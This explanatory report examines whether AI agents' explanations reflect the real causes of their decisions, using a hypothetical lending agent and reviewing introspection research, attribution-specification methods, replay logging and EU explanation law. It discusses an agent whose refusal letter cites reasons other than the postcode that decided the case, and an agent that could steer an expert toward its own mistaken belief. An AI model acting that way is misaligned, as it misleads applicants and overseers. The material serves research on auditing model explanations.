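For the third row, the researchers trained the models to state the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The original models failed in the first row, which shows that common sense couldn't supply the answers. The trained models' correlation of 0.75 is fairly close to the best that researchers have found for people reporting their own weights, about 0.80, but itleaves more than 40% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

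The last two rows concern 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set. The models relied on their own ideas of what, for example, Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. Training the models to report the random weights also improved their reports about these characters, which suggests that it taught them something more general than the answers for particular characters. But the models may be using common sense to produce these reports, since another model could probably guess what Jean Valjean would like. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to express an ordinary preference as a number.

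Plunkett and colleagues did not train another model on the same choices, so their experiment shows accurate reporting but not privileged access. They also say they did not test for introspection. When a model learned to choose low ceilings for Macbeth, it may have separately learned to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The report would then be correct because the same training produced both the report and the choice, even if the model did not draw on its process of choosing when it made the report. It would help to distinguish these possibilities if researchers changed how the model chooses, as Binder and colleagues did, and checked whether its reported weights change too.

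### Noticing a disturbance

Researchers can also put a known cause into a model's activations, where no outsider reading the transcript could find it. Jack Lindsey did this to Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 using concept injection, which adds a direction that represents a concept to the activations while the model runs. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. Claude detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In a 2026 study of open models, Qwen3-235B flagged up to 53.9% of injections with no false alarms, but it rarely named the right concept.

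The bank would gain little if the agent could detect an injected concept but not name it. If an engineer injected the concept of district A and the agent replied that something felt unusual, the agent would be right, but the engineer would not learn whether it had detected the district or something else, such as the applicant's income. Even if the agent named district A correctly, the engineer wouldn't know whether the injection had changed the decision, since the agent might have refused the applicant anyway.

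A model that reports an injection may be detecting only that something is unusual, not that its activations have changed. Singh and colleagues point out that every injection trial in Lindsey's experiment was also unusual, so a general sense that something was odd would produce the same answers. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had distinguished injections from normal trials at better than chance, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection.

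They couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey used. They accept that training could probably teach models to make the distinction, but they wouldn't count that ability as introspection in their strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states as well as use them. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some activation gets too large could detect injections without representing anything about itself.

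That requirement seems too demanding for the bank's purpose, because a simple mechanism could also produce faithful letters. But it would have to respond specifically to the postcode's influence, which a general alarm for unusual activations wouldn't do.

### Putting activations into words

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (2026) avoid asking the model anything. As The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes them, they consist of two separate components. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text description V(h), and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation R(V(h)). Reinforcement learning trains both to make the result match the original:

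R(V(h)) ≈ h

A good match shows that the description carries information about the activation, but the description may still be false when read as ordinary English. Because the two components learn together, they could come to use a phrase as a code for an activation unrelated to its ordinary meaning. The reconstructor could also ignore a false detail, in which case training would not penalize the verbalizer for including it. Made-up details are common. Descriptions get general topics right about 64% of the time, but specific details such as quotations and numbers only 24% of the time. A description of the lending agent's activations might correctly mention income but give a made-up amount.

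Checks outside the reconstruction provide better evidence that the descriptions can be true. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions indicated that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that its training data contained English prompts paired with replies in other languages, and later found such data. In a separate test, automated investigators had to work out why a deliberately miscalibrated model behaved as it did. They succeeded in only 12% of runs with the descriptions, but almost never with other tools, so the descriptions are useful for generating hypotheses.

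A true description could still mislead the applicant, because the agent has read the form and its activations presumably include information about the district whether or not it affected the decision. To test whether it did, an engineer could change "district A" to "district B" in the description, have the reconstructor produce the corresponding activation, and put it into the agent. If the refusal became an approval, that would be evidence that the district influenced the decision. But she would need to compare the result with those of other edits of similar size, since almost any large change to the activations might alter the decision.

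### What would count against a claim of self-knowledge

In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposed a general standard for such comparisons. The claim to test is that the computation that writes an explanation draws on the particular factor that drove the decision. To support it, an edit aimed at that factor has to change the explanation by more than a matched edit that carries no information about the factor:

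specificity = Δ(real edit) − Δ(matched edit)

Δ measures how far an edit moves the explanation in the expected direction. If the matched edit does nearly as well, the evidence fails.

Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to four small models that had not been specially trained to explain themselves. Each exam question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in less than 2% of cases for three of the four models and in 6.4% for the fourth. An explanation that omits the expert might still depend on the cue internally, so Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of evidence that it did.

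One of Eftekharizadeh's hypotheses was that a few components of the network account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation. These components might simply be important for writing any fluent text, so Eftekharizadeh compared them with random components of the same kind from the same layers. The chosen components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, less than the factor of 2 required in advance.

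Inserting activations copied from the moment of answering changed the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale, but inserting activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189. The change came from the disruption of inserting foreign activations, and the study detected no sensitivity to which option the expert had chosen.

The evidence that looked strongest was a set of directions in activation space from which the expert's choice could be decoded almost perfectly. In Llama 3.2 3B, erasing the relevant direction moved the explanation about 0.28% as much as actually changing the cue did. This effect was small but clearly above zero, and larger than the effect of erasing a random direction of similar shape. Eftekharizadeh then fitted directions by the same procedure after scrambling the records of which option the expert had named. Erasing these meaningless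 directions produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, but the standard required less than half. The result therefore failed this test, although it had passed the comparison with a random direction.

A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met the standard on one test. But the edits along the real direction were roughly three to twelve times larger than the control edits, which could explain why they had more effect. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with this caveat and did not change the rule after seeing the result.

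Failing the standard means only that the evidence doesn't establish the claim. The edits changed a single position in the text, and the sentence about the expert was still in the prompt, so the explanation could have drawn on that sentence through other positions. The experiment also always fixed the answer at the expert's option, so models sometimes had to justify an answer they would not have given. A bias acquired in training, such as the lending agent's reaction to district A, might be harder to find than a sentence in a prompt.

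A model trained to explain itself would be more revealing to test, because its explanations would often mention the hint or the postcode, and edits could change that. Suppose the engineer altered the agent's record of how the district had affected its decision. If the letter then stopped citing the postcode, and matched edits did not change the letter, she would have good evidence that the letter drew on the decision itself. If the letter still cited the postcode, the agent might have learned a pattern, or the letter might depend on activations that she had not edited.

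## The view that attribution logic should be specified before deployment

A bank could also write down, before building an agent, which causes the agent must consider, in what order, and how it should trace an outcome back to them. These rules are the agent's attribution logic. In January 2026, Yu and Zhao, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published a detailed method for writing such rules, called 4D-ARE (4-Dimensional Attribution-Driven Agent Requirements Engineering). It is for agents that explain to managers what caused business results, rather than why the agents themselves made a decision.

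The method grew out of the regional manager's question about her deposit shortfall. The bank's agent had access to all the relevant data and used ReAct, a common technique in which an agent alternates between writing a thought, calling a tool and reading the result. Every step worked, but the agent only listed some figures and advised the team to improve them. Yu and Zhao blame the designers, who had never told the agent what to reason about. Their argument runs as follows:

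- People who ask why a result was poor want causes they can act on, not more figures.
- Techniques such as ReAct settle how an agent reasons, but not which causes it considers.
- Experienced managers know which causes matter, but much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to state it.
- Designers should therefore draw the knowledge out of the experts and write it down before they build the agent.

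The best reason to take this view seriously is that every agent that answers "why" questions already has some attribution logic. If nobody writes it down, it comes from the model's training data or an engineer's guess at a prompt, and no manager has reviewed it. A branch manager can read a written list of causes of low deposits, such as staffing and customer visits, and point out any that are missing.

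### Four kinds of cause and five layers

4D-ARE sorts everything a manager might ask about into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples from the bank | How fast it changes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Deposits against target | Daily | Report the figure |
| Process | Customer visits, cross-selling | Weekly | Interpret and recommend |
| Support | Staffing, marketing campaigns | Monthly | Offer open-ended suggestions |
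| Long-term | Competition, digital habits | Quarterly or slower | Report the figure |

The dimensions form a causal chain in which long-term conditions constrain support, support enables process, and process produces results. When a result falls short, the agent traces the chain backwards to find which activity failed, then which resource was missing, then what changed outside the bank. Yu and Zhao call an answer "attribution-complete" only if it covers every dimension along the chain. Managers need to know about process to see what to change, and about competition to avoid attempting something futile.

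They give two arguments for having four dimensions. The weaker one matches the dimensions to Pearl's three levels. It puts results at the association level, process at the intervention level, and both support and long-term at the counterfactual level. But Pearl's levels are kinds of question, and one can ask each kind about any cause. "Would deposits have been higher with more visits?" is as counterfactual as the same question about staff.

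The other argument comes from control theory, in which engineers describe a system with two equations:

- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))
- y(t) = g(x(t), v(t))

Here y is the output, x the system's internal state, u the action someone takes, w a disturbance from outside and v an error in measurement. Yu and Zhao match y to results, x to support, u to process and w to long-term conditions. In these equations the disturbance changes the state directly, whatever action anyone takes, but in the 4D-ARE chain outside conditions can affect results only through resources and activities. For example, a rival that offers better interest can take deposits from a region where staffing and visits haven't changed, and the chain has no arrow for this direct effect.

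*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) explains that a missing arrow in a causal graph rules out one thing influencing another, whereas an arrow means only that the influence is possible. Yu and Zhao concede that they haven't derived the four dimensions from theory, and that three or five might also work.

To turn the dimensions into an agent, designers write a specification in five layers:

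1. The question inventory lists what the agent monitors. For the bank, interviews with the chief operating officer, branch managers and data analysts produced 12 questions.
2. The attribution model says which questions explain which. A deposit shortfall leads to customer visits, then to the share of the bank's products that customers hold, then to cross-selling.
3. The data mapping says where each figure comes from, such as a database query or a quarterly report.
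4. The dual-track logic holds rules for interpreting figures and making recommendations. If high-value customers hold less than 30% of the products on offer, for example, the agent points this out and suggests bundled offers.
5. The boundary constraints list what the agent must not do, such as recommend that the bank dismiss someone.

The layers compile into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The bank's system prompt was about 200 lines long. Connecting the data took around 60% of the work, and the attribution model took about 15%.

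### From the manager's question to the answer

Yu and Zhao compare answers to the question of why the Eastern region was underperforming on growth in the customer assets it manages. An agent with only a general instruction to help managers replied that growth was at 88% of target. It added that the region's 45 relationship managers made 4.2 visits a week and that customers held 24% of the available products, and it said the team should improve these figures.

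The agent with the specification gave the same result, then called customer visits the "primary driver" because they were 28% below the regional average. It noted that customers held 24% of the products against a benchmark of 41%. Staffing was adequate, but marketing campaigns had reached 67% coverage, below the 80% threshold, and three competitors had entered the market in six months. It recommended reviewing how the team covered high-value customers and providing coaching in cross-selling.

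A manager would surely prefer this answer, but its main claim doesn't follow from the specification. The compiled prompt's path for growth in assets includes products held, cross-selling, new customers and departing customers, but not visits. The rule for flagging low visits also requires a shortfall of more than 30% from the branch average, so a 28% shortfall might not trigger it. In a third version, the agent also used ReAct and recorded each lookup. It checked products, cross-selling, staffing, campaigns and competitors, but never visits, yet it supposedly reached the same answer.

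Yu and Zhao say that the record makes the agent's reasoning auditable, and it does let a reader notice the gap. The gap may be a slip in writing the example, since they constructed the published figures to protect the bank's data. Still, the record contains no evidence that visits were a cause, and a manager would act on that cause first.

Calling visits the "primary" cause needs separate evidence, because they could be a real but minor cause. *OR-License* (2026), which evaluates agents on planning and scheduling problems, includes instructions that forbid an agent to name a main cause without evidence for the ranking, or to present a wholly unsupported explanation as a cause by adding "possibly". The 4D-ARE prompt tells the agent to separate observation from inference and to acknowledge other explanations, but its main safeguard against overconfidence is hedged wording such as "suggests"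 and "may reflect". To find out how much visits contributed, the bank would need a method like the one in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), which calculates how much each cause contributed to a change in a business metric.

### What the pilot measured

Yu and Zhao also compared the two agents on 20 queries they constructed to reflect typical use. The table shows the average per answer.

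| Measure | General instruction | 4D-ARE |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 89 | 156 |
| Dimensions covered | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Causal factors named | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Specific recommendations | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Boundary violations | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The number of causes per 100 tokens rose from about 1.7 to 2.7, so longer answers don't fully explain the extra causes. But the agent's prompt included an instruction not to skip any dimension, so an average of 3.8 out of 4 mostly shows that the model followed instructions. The fall in violations has a similar explanation. Violations were recommendations about personnel, unfounded claims or overconfident language, and the other agent had received only a general instruction. A fairer comparison would have given the other agent an equally long prompt, written by an engineer who knew the bank's rules but didn't use the four dimensions.

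The more serious problem is that counting causes doesn't show whether they are true. Suppose the region missed its target only because one large company withdrew its money to buy a factory. An answer that blamed visits, cross-selling, campaigns and competitors would be wrong, but it would score higher than the correct answer because it names four causes instead of one. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) uses a more demanding rubric for language models that diagnose faults in cloud computing. Annotators mark each proposed cause for errors such as invented evidence or misread metrics, as when a model cites *falling* memory use as a sign of a memory leak. Nobody checked the 4D-ARE answers this way, and because the figures were constructed, there was no real Eastern region to check them against.

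Yu and Zhao acknowledge most of this. A single rater did the counting, and they claim no statistical significance. They describe the results as preliminary evidence rather than validated findings and leave rigorous evaluation to future work. Their evidence that experts find the method natural comes from three people, the chief operating officer and two branch managers. The paper went online on 8 January 2026 and has only one version. No independent test of 4D-ARE appears to have followed.

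Related methods have better evidence, though again from their own developers. *Flow-of-Action* (2025) gives agents written operating procedures for finding faults in an online shopping system. The researchers injected the faults themselves, so they knew the true causes. Their system located the fault 64% of the time, compared with 35% for ReAct, a general reasoning technique. This supports the claim that experts can supply something such techniques lack. But the system also added several specialised agents, so the procedures may not account for all of the improvement.

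In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert Domain Knowledge?*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) describe a study at Siemens in which they interviewed two experts and built the experts' rules into an agent that charts engineering simulations. One rule was to draw a dashed line for any quantity that had not yet reached a stable value. Twelve evaluators rated the charts 2.60 out of 3 on average, against 0.85 for a system that had code examples but no expert rules. The study shows that written expertise can improve an agent's output, but it tested only charts at one company and did not test causal claims.

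### Whether the experts know the causes

The Siemens experts could state their rules, but Yu and Zhao found that bank managers often couldn't state a causal chain, though they could recognise one, with comments such as "Yes, that's the order I'd check things." People don't necessarily check things in causal order, however. A mechanic may test the battery first because it takes ten seconds. This is a weakness in the bank's attribution model, which encodes the sequence that managers instinctively follow when deposits are low.

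Experts can also be wrong about the causes. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, warns that experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation or don't understand the system well enough. At the bank, visits may go up with deposits because relationship managers call on customers who already have money to place, rather than because the visits bring in deposits. An expert would see the same pattern under either explanation, even over many years.

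Experience doesn't reliably correct such mistakes. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a trap in which people who ignore a factor never learn that it matters, and may grow more confident in the factors they track. Researchers have observed this trap among seaweed farmers. A specification could make it worse. None of the bank's 12 questions is directly about the interest it pays on deposits, and the agent isn't allowed to report data from outside its sources. Unless the competition report covers interest rates, the agent will keep explaining shortfalls by the causes on its list.

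How experts are asked also matters. In an experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues review, people interacted with a system of three variables for 100 rounds, then answered a list of questions about what interventions would do and drew a causal diagram. Their answers predicted their choices well, but their diagrams predicted neither their choices nor their answers. In another study, two coders turned people's written accounts of inflation into causal graphs and drew exactly the same graph 51% of the time. When one coder's graph included an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time. The 4D-ARE chains consist largely of indirect effects.

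Yu and Zhao report better agreement. Two analysts who separately built the attribution model for the deposit shortfall produced the same main path and overlapped on 80% of the secondary factors. This is some evidence that the method is consistent, but the test covered one question, and the analysts used the same template and could have made the same mistake.

These findings suggest asking the experts for predictions instead of chains. For example, the bank could ask them how much deposits would rise if every relationship manager made two more visits a week. It has more than 200 relationship managers, so it could test the predictions by asking a randomly chosen half to make the extra visits and comparing the results.

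The specification could also record how confident the experts are in each link. In *Investigating the validity of structure learning algorithms in identifying risk factors for intervention in patients with diabetes* (2024), an expert drew a graph linking 22 variables. The graph had 37 links with only high-confidence links included, 51 with moderate-confidence links added, and 56 with low-confidence links added as well. The 4D-ARE prompt requires the agent to say which links are confirmed and which are hypothetical, but the specification lists the chains only as question numbers and doesn't mark which links are confirmed.

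Other researchers treat expert opinion as evidence to combine with data. *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery of Mixtures of Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2025) simulates an expert who is right 90% of the time and gives more reliable opinions more influence. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) proposes asking many experts about pairs of variables and finding the causal graph that best fits their answers. *CausalChat* (2024) has an expert and a language model develop the graph together, and three experts who tried it praised it for suggesting factors that people overlook.

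*Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) discusses methods that work without a graph. They rank possible causes by how unusual their values are, commonly assuming that the true cause looks the most unusual. That assumption seems reasonable for a crashed server, but less so for a bank, where a slow decline in visits might do more harm than an unusual month in the marketing figures.

### Revising the causes during use

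Even a correct specification goes out of date. Customers who move to a banking app may no longer care about visits, but the agent will keep tracing shortfalls to visits until someone edits the file. Yu and Zhao acknowledge that their chains are static and recommend revising them periodically. They point out that designers can revise one layer without rebuilding the rest, and they list detecting stale chains as future work.

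*EvoCause* (2026) describes one way to update a causal graph used to find the few alarms that started a cascade of alarms. A program learns the graph from past logs, and experts' diagnoses of old incidents then show where it is wrong. A language model proposes changes to the graph's arrows, and ordinary code rejects invalid graphs and keeps the one that best fits the diagnoses. On synthetic data, the share of incidents with exactly the right starting alarms identified was 9.4 percentage points higher with the revised graph than with the unrevised one.

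*Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain, 2025) makes the more ambitious proposal that people and agents revise their causal beliefs together as they work. In its example, an agent called Lev assists a physics teacher, Dr. Di, whose student Ty misapplies one of Newton's laws. An ordinary assistant might prescribe a worksheet, but Lev notices that Ty's diagrams are right while the verbal explanations are wrong, and suggests that the vocabulary may be the problem. Lev and Dr. Di test this idea, Dr. Di changes the lesson, and both remember the result for next time.

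At the bank, the agent might notice that a branch with few visits had met its target, ask the manager why, and learn that the branch's customers use the app. Under 4D-ARE, the agent could not account for that exception until the specification was next revised.

Jain sketches an objective for training such agents:

J ≈ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

The first term is the total reward for the task, with later rewards discounted by γ. The quantity d_W measures how far the agent's causal beliefs differ from the expert's, d_G measures how far their goals differ, and each λ sets the weight of a difference. Taken literally, the formula rewards an agent for agreeing with an expert who is wrong. Jain rejects that reading and wants the agent to present contrary evidence and help the expert reconsider. But an agent could also reduce d_W by persuading the expert to adopt the agent's own mistaken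 belief. Jain lists how to prevent such manipulation as an open question.

Collaborative Causal Sensemaking is a research agenda without experimental support. It addresses the complaint that a written specification doesn't change, but a model that changes with every conversation is harder to review than a file the bank approved in March.

### Explaining the agent's own answer

Neither method shows what caused the agent's output. Suppose the bank writes an attribution logic for loan refusals that traces a refusal to a failed affordability check, the failed check to low income, and the low income to a weak local job market. The lending agent's letter would now give the applicant this explanation. But her postcode would still have decided the case, so the letter would be more convincing but no more faithful to the real cause.

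Yu and Zhao distinguish their method from *MACIE* and A2P, which try to explain why an agent did something, whereas theirs specifies what an agent should reason about. They also say that the attribution model makes the agent's reasoning explicit, but it makes only the agent's instructions explicit. A language model can ignore an instruction, or follow it only in how it words the answer.

An engineer could test the agent's explanation by changing its inputs. She could change the Eastern region's visits from 28% below average to 10% above and ask the question again. If the agent still named visits as the primary driver, the figure hadn't mattered. She could then restore the original figure and move visits to the end of the chain in the prompt. If the agent now named a different primary driver, its ranking had come from the order of the list, not from what happened in the region.

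A specification can explain an output when it computes that output. In *EvoCause*, the language model only helps revise the graph. For a new incident, the graph alone determines which alarms no other alarm in the incident could have caused, so anyone can trace the answer to particular arrows in the graph. Ulan uulu and colleagues likewise wrote some of their experts' rules as ordinary code, although a language model still produced the charts.

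A bank could specify its attribution logic before deployment by having a fixed rule decide loan applications from income, instalments and payment history, and using the language model only to write the refusal letters. An applicant's postcode could then affect the decision only by affecting one of those three inputs. The bank would give up whatever the model could learn from the rest of the application, including what applicants write about themselves.

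## What must be fixed and recorded in advance for an attribution to be checked

If the bank lets a language model decide refusals, it has another reason to prepare before deployment, even if the model ignores its prompt. Suppose the applicant complains two years after her refusal. To find out whether her postcode decided the case, an engineer has to run the same agent on the same form, with the same reply from the credit bureau, and change only the postcode. The engineer can't do this if the bank kept only the decision and the letter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes the same point about agents that work on large codebases, where the evidence a reviewer needs is absent unless the surrounding system records it.

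Mahale started from the causal calculations and derived twelve requirements for what an agent would have to record. Each is included because some calculation fails or gets worse without it. No company has tried to meet them yet. Mahale claims only that such a record makes attribution possible, not that the attribution will be accurate.

### A claim that someone else could check

"The postcode caused the refusal" is too vague for a second engineer to check. She would need to know at least:

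- which outcome the claim explains, and against what alternative (refusal rather than approval)
- which factor changed, and to what (the postcode, from district A to district B)
- what happened at later steps (the agent decided them again, with new random draws)
- what stayed the same (the rest of the form, the bureau's reply, the model and its software)
- what the result was (refusal in 95 of 100 runs before the change and 10 of 100 after it)

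If the claim is about a step instead of a postcode, the rule for choosing the step must also be fixed in advance. The two rules that Mahale compared usually identified different steps, so a bank could exploit the choice after a complaint. It could use the rule that attributes the decision to a credit record retrieved from another company instead of the rule that attributes it to its own agent's recommendation. Either statement would be defensible, and a reader who saw only one wouldn't know that the bank had a choice. Claims about components inside a network have a similar problem. In a companion study of such claims, Mahale reports that the conclusion flipped for 73.2% of pairs of defensible analyses.

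Medical researchers limit this freedom by registering their analysis before they see the data. The bank could likewise record which question its attributions will answer, and how it will calculate them, before the first application arrives. An engineer could still investigate other questions later, as long as she disclosed that she had not chosen them in advance.

### The twelve requirements

The table applies Mahale's requirements to the lending agent.

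| | What the bank keeps | What an engineer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run's identifier, the order of its steps, and which step used which output | See which credit record the recommendation relied on |
| 2 | Each step's type, such as model call, retrieval or tool call | Choose an intervention that makes sense for it |
| 3 | The exact input and output of every step | Substitute an altered form or bureau reply |
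| 4 | The fixed rule that turns a recommendation into a refusal | Measure effects on the decision itself |
| 5 | The key behind every random draw | Reuse the original draws after a change |
| 6 | The probabilities from which the model chose each token | Keep the altered run as close as possible to the original |
| 7 | The versions of the model, software and hardware | Tell the effect of a change from the effect of an upgrade |
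| 8 | Whether each tool is safe to run again | Avoid paying out a loan during a test |
| 9 | What outside databases returned, and when | Test the agent on the same facts |
| 10 | All of this for as long as the technical documentation | Investigate a late complaint |
| 11 | The name of whoever holds each part, and a shared identifier | Join the bank's records to its suppliers' |
| 12 | Effects with their signs, and how often a derived score was undefined | Notice when a step worked against itself |

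The first four requirements let someone reconstruct a run, and Mahale thinks most monitoring tools already deliver about this much. For the third, the bank may store a hash, a short code computed from the content, as long as it can still retrieve the content. If anyone later edits the bureau's reply, the hash will no longer match. The fourth rules out using a second language model to decide whether the agent's prose amounts to a refusal, because that model might classify the same prose differently on different runs, which would add variation to every measured effect.

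A reconstructed run is useful even if nobody can replay it. *From Features to Actions* (2026) compares scoring the importance of input features with checking an agent's recorded steps against a rubric. The feature scores gave stable rankings for single predictions but couldn't reliably diagnose failures in agents' runs, whereas the rubric consistently located where behaviour broke down. Agents lost track of the state of their task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. The study reports that this "reduces success probability by 49%", but comparing failed and successful runs supports only an association, because hard tasks might cause both the lapses and the failures.

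Requirements 5 to 9 allow a replay, which Mahale considers the important advance. The fifth is the easiest to get wrong, because with an ordinary random number generator, one extra lookup for a district B applicant shifts every later draw. In Mahale's design, each draw therefore depends only on the run's identifier, the step's position and the repetition number. The bank has to build this in from the start because it can't add it to past decisions.

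For the eighth, the bank sorts its tools into four classes. The affordability calculator is pure, since it only returns an answer. Setting a "reviewed" flag is idempotent, because setting it twice has the same result as setting it once. Reserving money for a loan is reversible. Paying the money out is unsafe to repeat, so a replay has to block the payment and record that it did.

The seventh requirement seems incomplete because it identifies the model and the machines but doesn't oblige anyone to keep them. If the supplier withdraws the model after a year, the engineer will know which model she needs but won't be able to run it.

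### What European law requires

If the bank also uses the agent in Austria, the EU's AI Act applies. The Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use. Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision from the deployer, here the bank, but not from the provider that built the system. MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* criticises this split, and Mahale notes that the provider has the best access to the system's internals but owes the affected person nothing under the article.

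Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal, Article 86 of the Act applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The regulation postponed the duties to keep technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) and automatic logs (Article 12) to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Mahale points out that for sixteen months people have a right to an explanation, but no provider has a duty under these articles to keep the records that could support one.

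The right may be weaker than this suggests. Another amendment in the same regulation exempts operators of high-risk systems from the Act if the systems were in service before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would stop an Austrian applicant from using Article 86 against a bank whose agent is already running. The rules that classify systems as high-risk also start only in December 2027, which gives the bank another argument. But the regulation's preamble presents the exemption mainly as time for providers to adapt and doesn't mention taking explanations away from applicants, so a court will probably have to decide.

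Even when the logging duty starts, it won't guarantee that the record in the table is kept. Article 12 ties the logs to identifying risks, monitoring the product after sale and monitoring by the deployer. A log could serve all of these purposes without showing which step determined a particular refusal. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. A technical standard might supply the detail, but the Commission's request for that standard refers back to Article 12. A draft on logging was in public enquiry until 20 August 2026, and its contents aren't public. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, but logs need be kept for only six months. Banks keep logs under financial record-keeping rules, which weren't designed for causal questions.

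Mahale concludes that Article 86 doesn't require attribution to components. On this reading, the system's role is its part in the procedure and the main elements are the substance of a human decision, so explaining them doesn't require explaining how the system produced its output. This reading fits a case where a loan officer reads the agent's recommendation and then makes up his own mind. It fits less well when the agent decides alone, because there is no human decision, and whatever caused the agent's decision looks like a main element.

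Others read the article more broadly. Its recital states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights (copy on Springlex). *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. An applicant can hardly challenge discrimination by district if the explanation leaves out the district. But she could challenge it without knowing which retrieval or model call transmitted the district's influence, so the broad reading supports a causal account of the inputs more than a causal account of the steps. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, think the article leaves many questions open and that courts can draw on cases under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

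The most relevant of those cases is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A woman known as CK wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received, including a score, showed that her credit was very good. Much like the lending agent's letter, the account she was given didn't fit the decision.

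The Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A plausible account of how lenders usually decide wouldn't meet that standard. Nor would a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could, however, find it enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which for the refused applicant would be "With a postcode in district B, you would have got the loan."

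The judgment permits but doesn't require that kind of explanation, and it doesn't require attribution to steps. But a bank that runs an opaque agent can't honestly write the sentence unless someone has rerun the agent with the other postcode. For automated refusals, the GDPR therefore comes closer than Article 86 to requiring a causal explanation. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right, and AlgoSoc suggests it arguably adds little. But *Déjà vu?*, a legal comparison of the two, finds that Article 86 gives complementary protection. The difference would matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision, because the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court has extended it to some partly automated ones.

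The AI Act mentions causes in one place, Article 73(6). After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate it, and must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. Mahale considers this the closest the Act comes to addressing attribution, but the provision doesn't specify any record for the investigators to use.

### Cost, privacy and old software

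Mahale estimates that six of the twelve requirements would cost the bank little, because they change what it records and not how much. The fifth adds no cost if the bank adopts it at the design stage. The cost of the third and ninth grows with the number of runs, because the bank has to store every input, output and database reply. The tenth and eleventh are matters of policy more than engineering, and the bank can't meet the eleventh without its suppliers. Mahale considers the sixth, storing the token probabilities, the expensive one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, a run of 2,000 tokens would take up 400 megabytes, and a million applications would take up 400 terabytes. Attribution is still possible without the stored probabilities, but estimates of indirect effects are less precise. The bank may not need to store them while the original model still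 runs, because replaying the unaltered run produces them again, so the requirement is mainly a precaution in case the bank loses the model.

Privacy is harder to deal with because a replayable record contains the whole form, the bureau's reply and everything the agent wrote about the applicant. Mahale wants the bank to keep this record for as long as it keeps the documentation, but the GDPR limits how long organisations may store personal data, and Mahale acknowledges not having analysed the conflict. Hashes don't resolve this conflict, since the content has to stay retrievable. To learn whether the district was a proxy for ethnicity, the bank would also need data on applicants' ethnicity, which the European Union's 2026 regulation allows deployers to process for detecting bias only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

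The judgment in CK's case offers a partial answer. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, CK's values and a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. Much of that could be a trade secret or other people's data. The Court of Justice ruled that a company objecting on those grounds must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure could work for an agent's record. An expert could replay the refusal for the court, and the applicant would learn the result without seeing the bank's prompt or anyone else's file. This would limit who reads the records, but the bank would still have to store them.

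Time causes the most trouble for replay, because exact replay can fail after a change of hardware or software. After ten years, there might be no machine left that can replay the record. The bank could avoid this by running a standard set of tests on the day of each refusal. It could change the postcode, income, name and loan amount in turn, repeat each version enough times to allow for randomness, and store the results. An applicant who complained in 2036 would then get an answer computed while the agent still existed. With 20 runs for each of the four changes and 20 for the original form, each refusal would require 100 extra runs.

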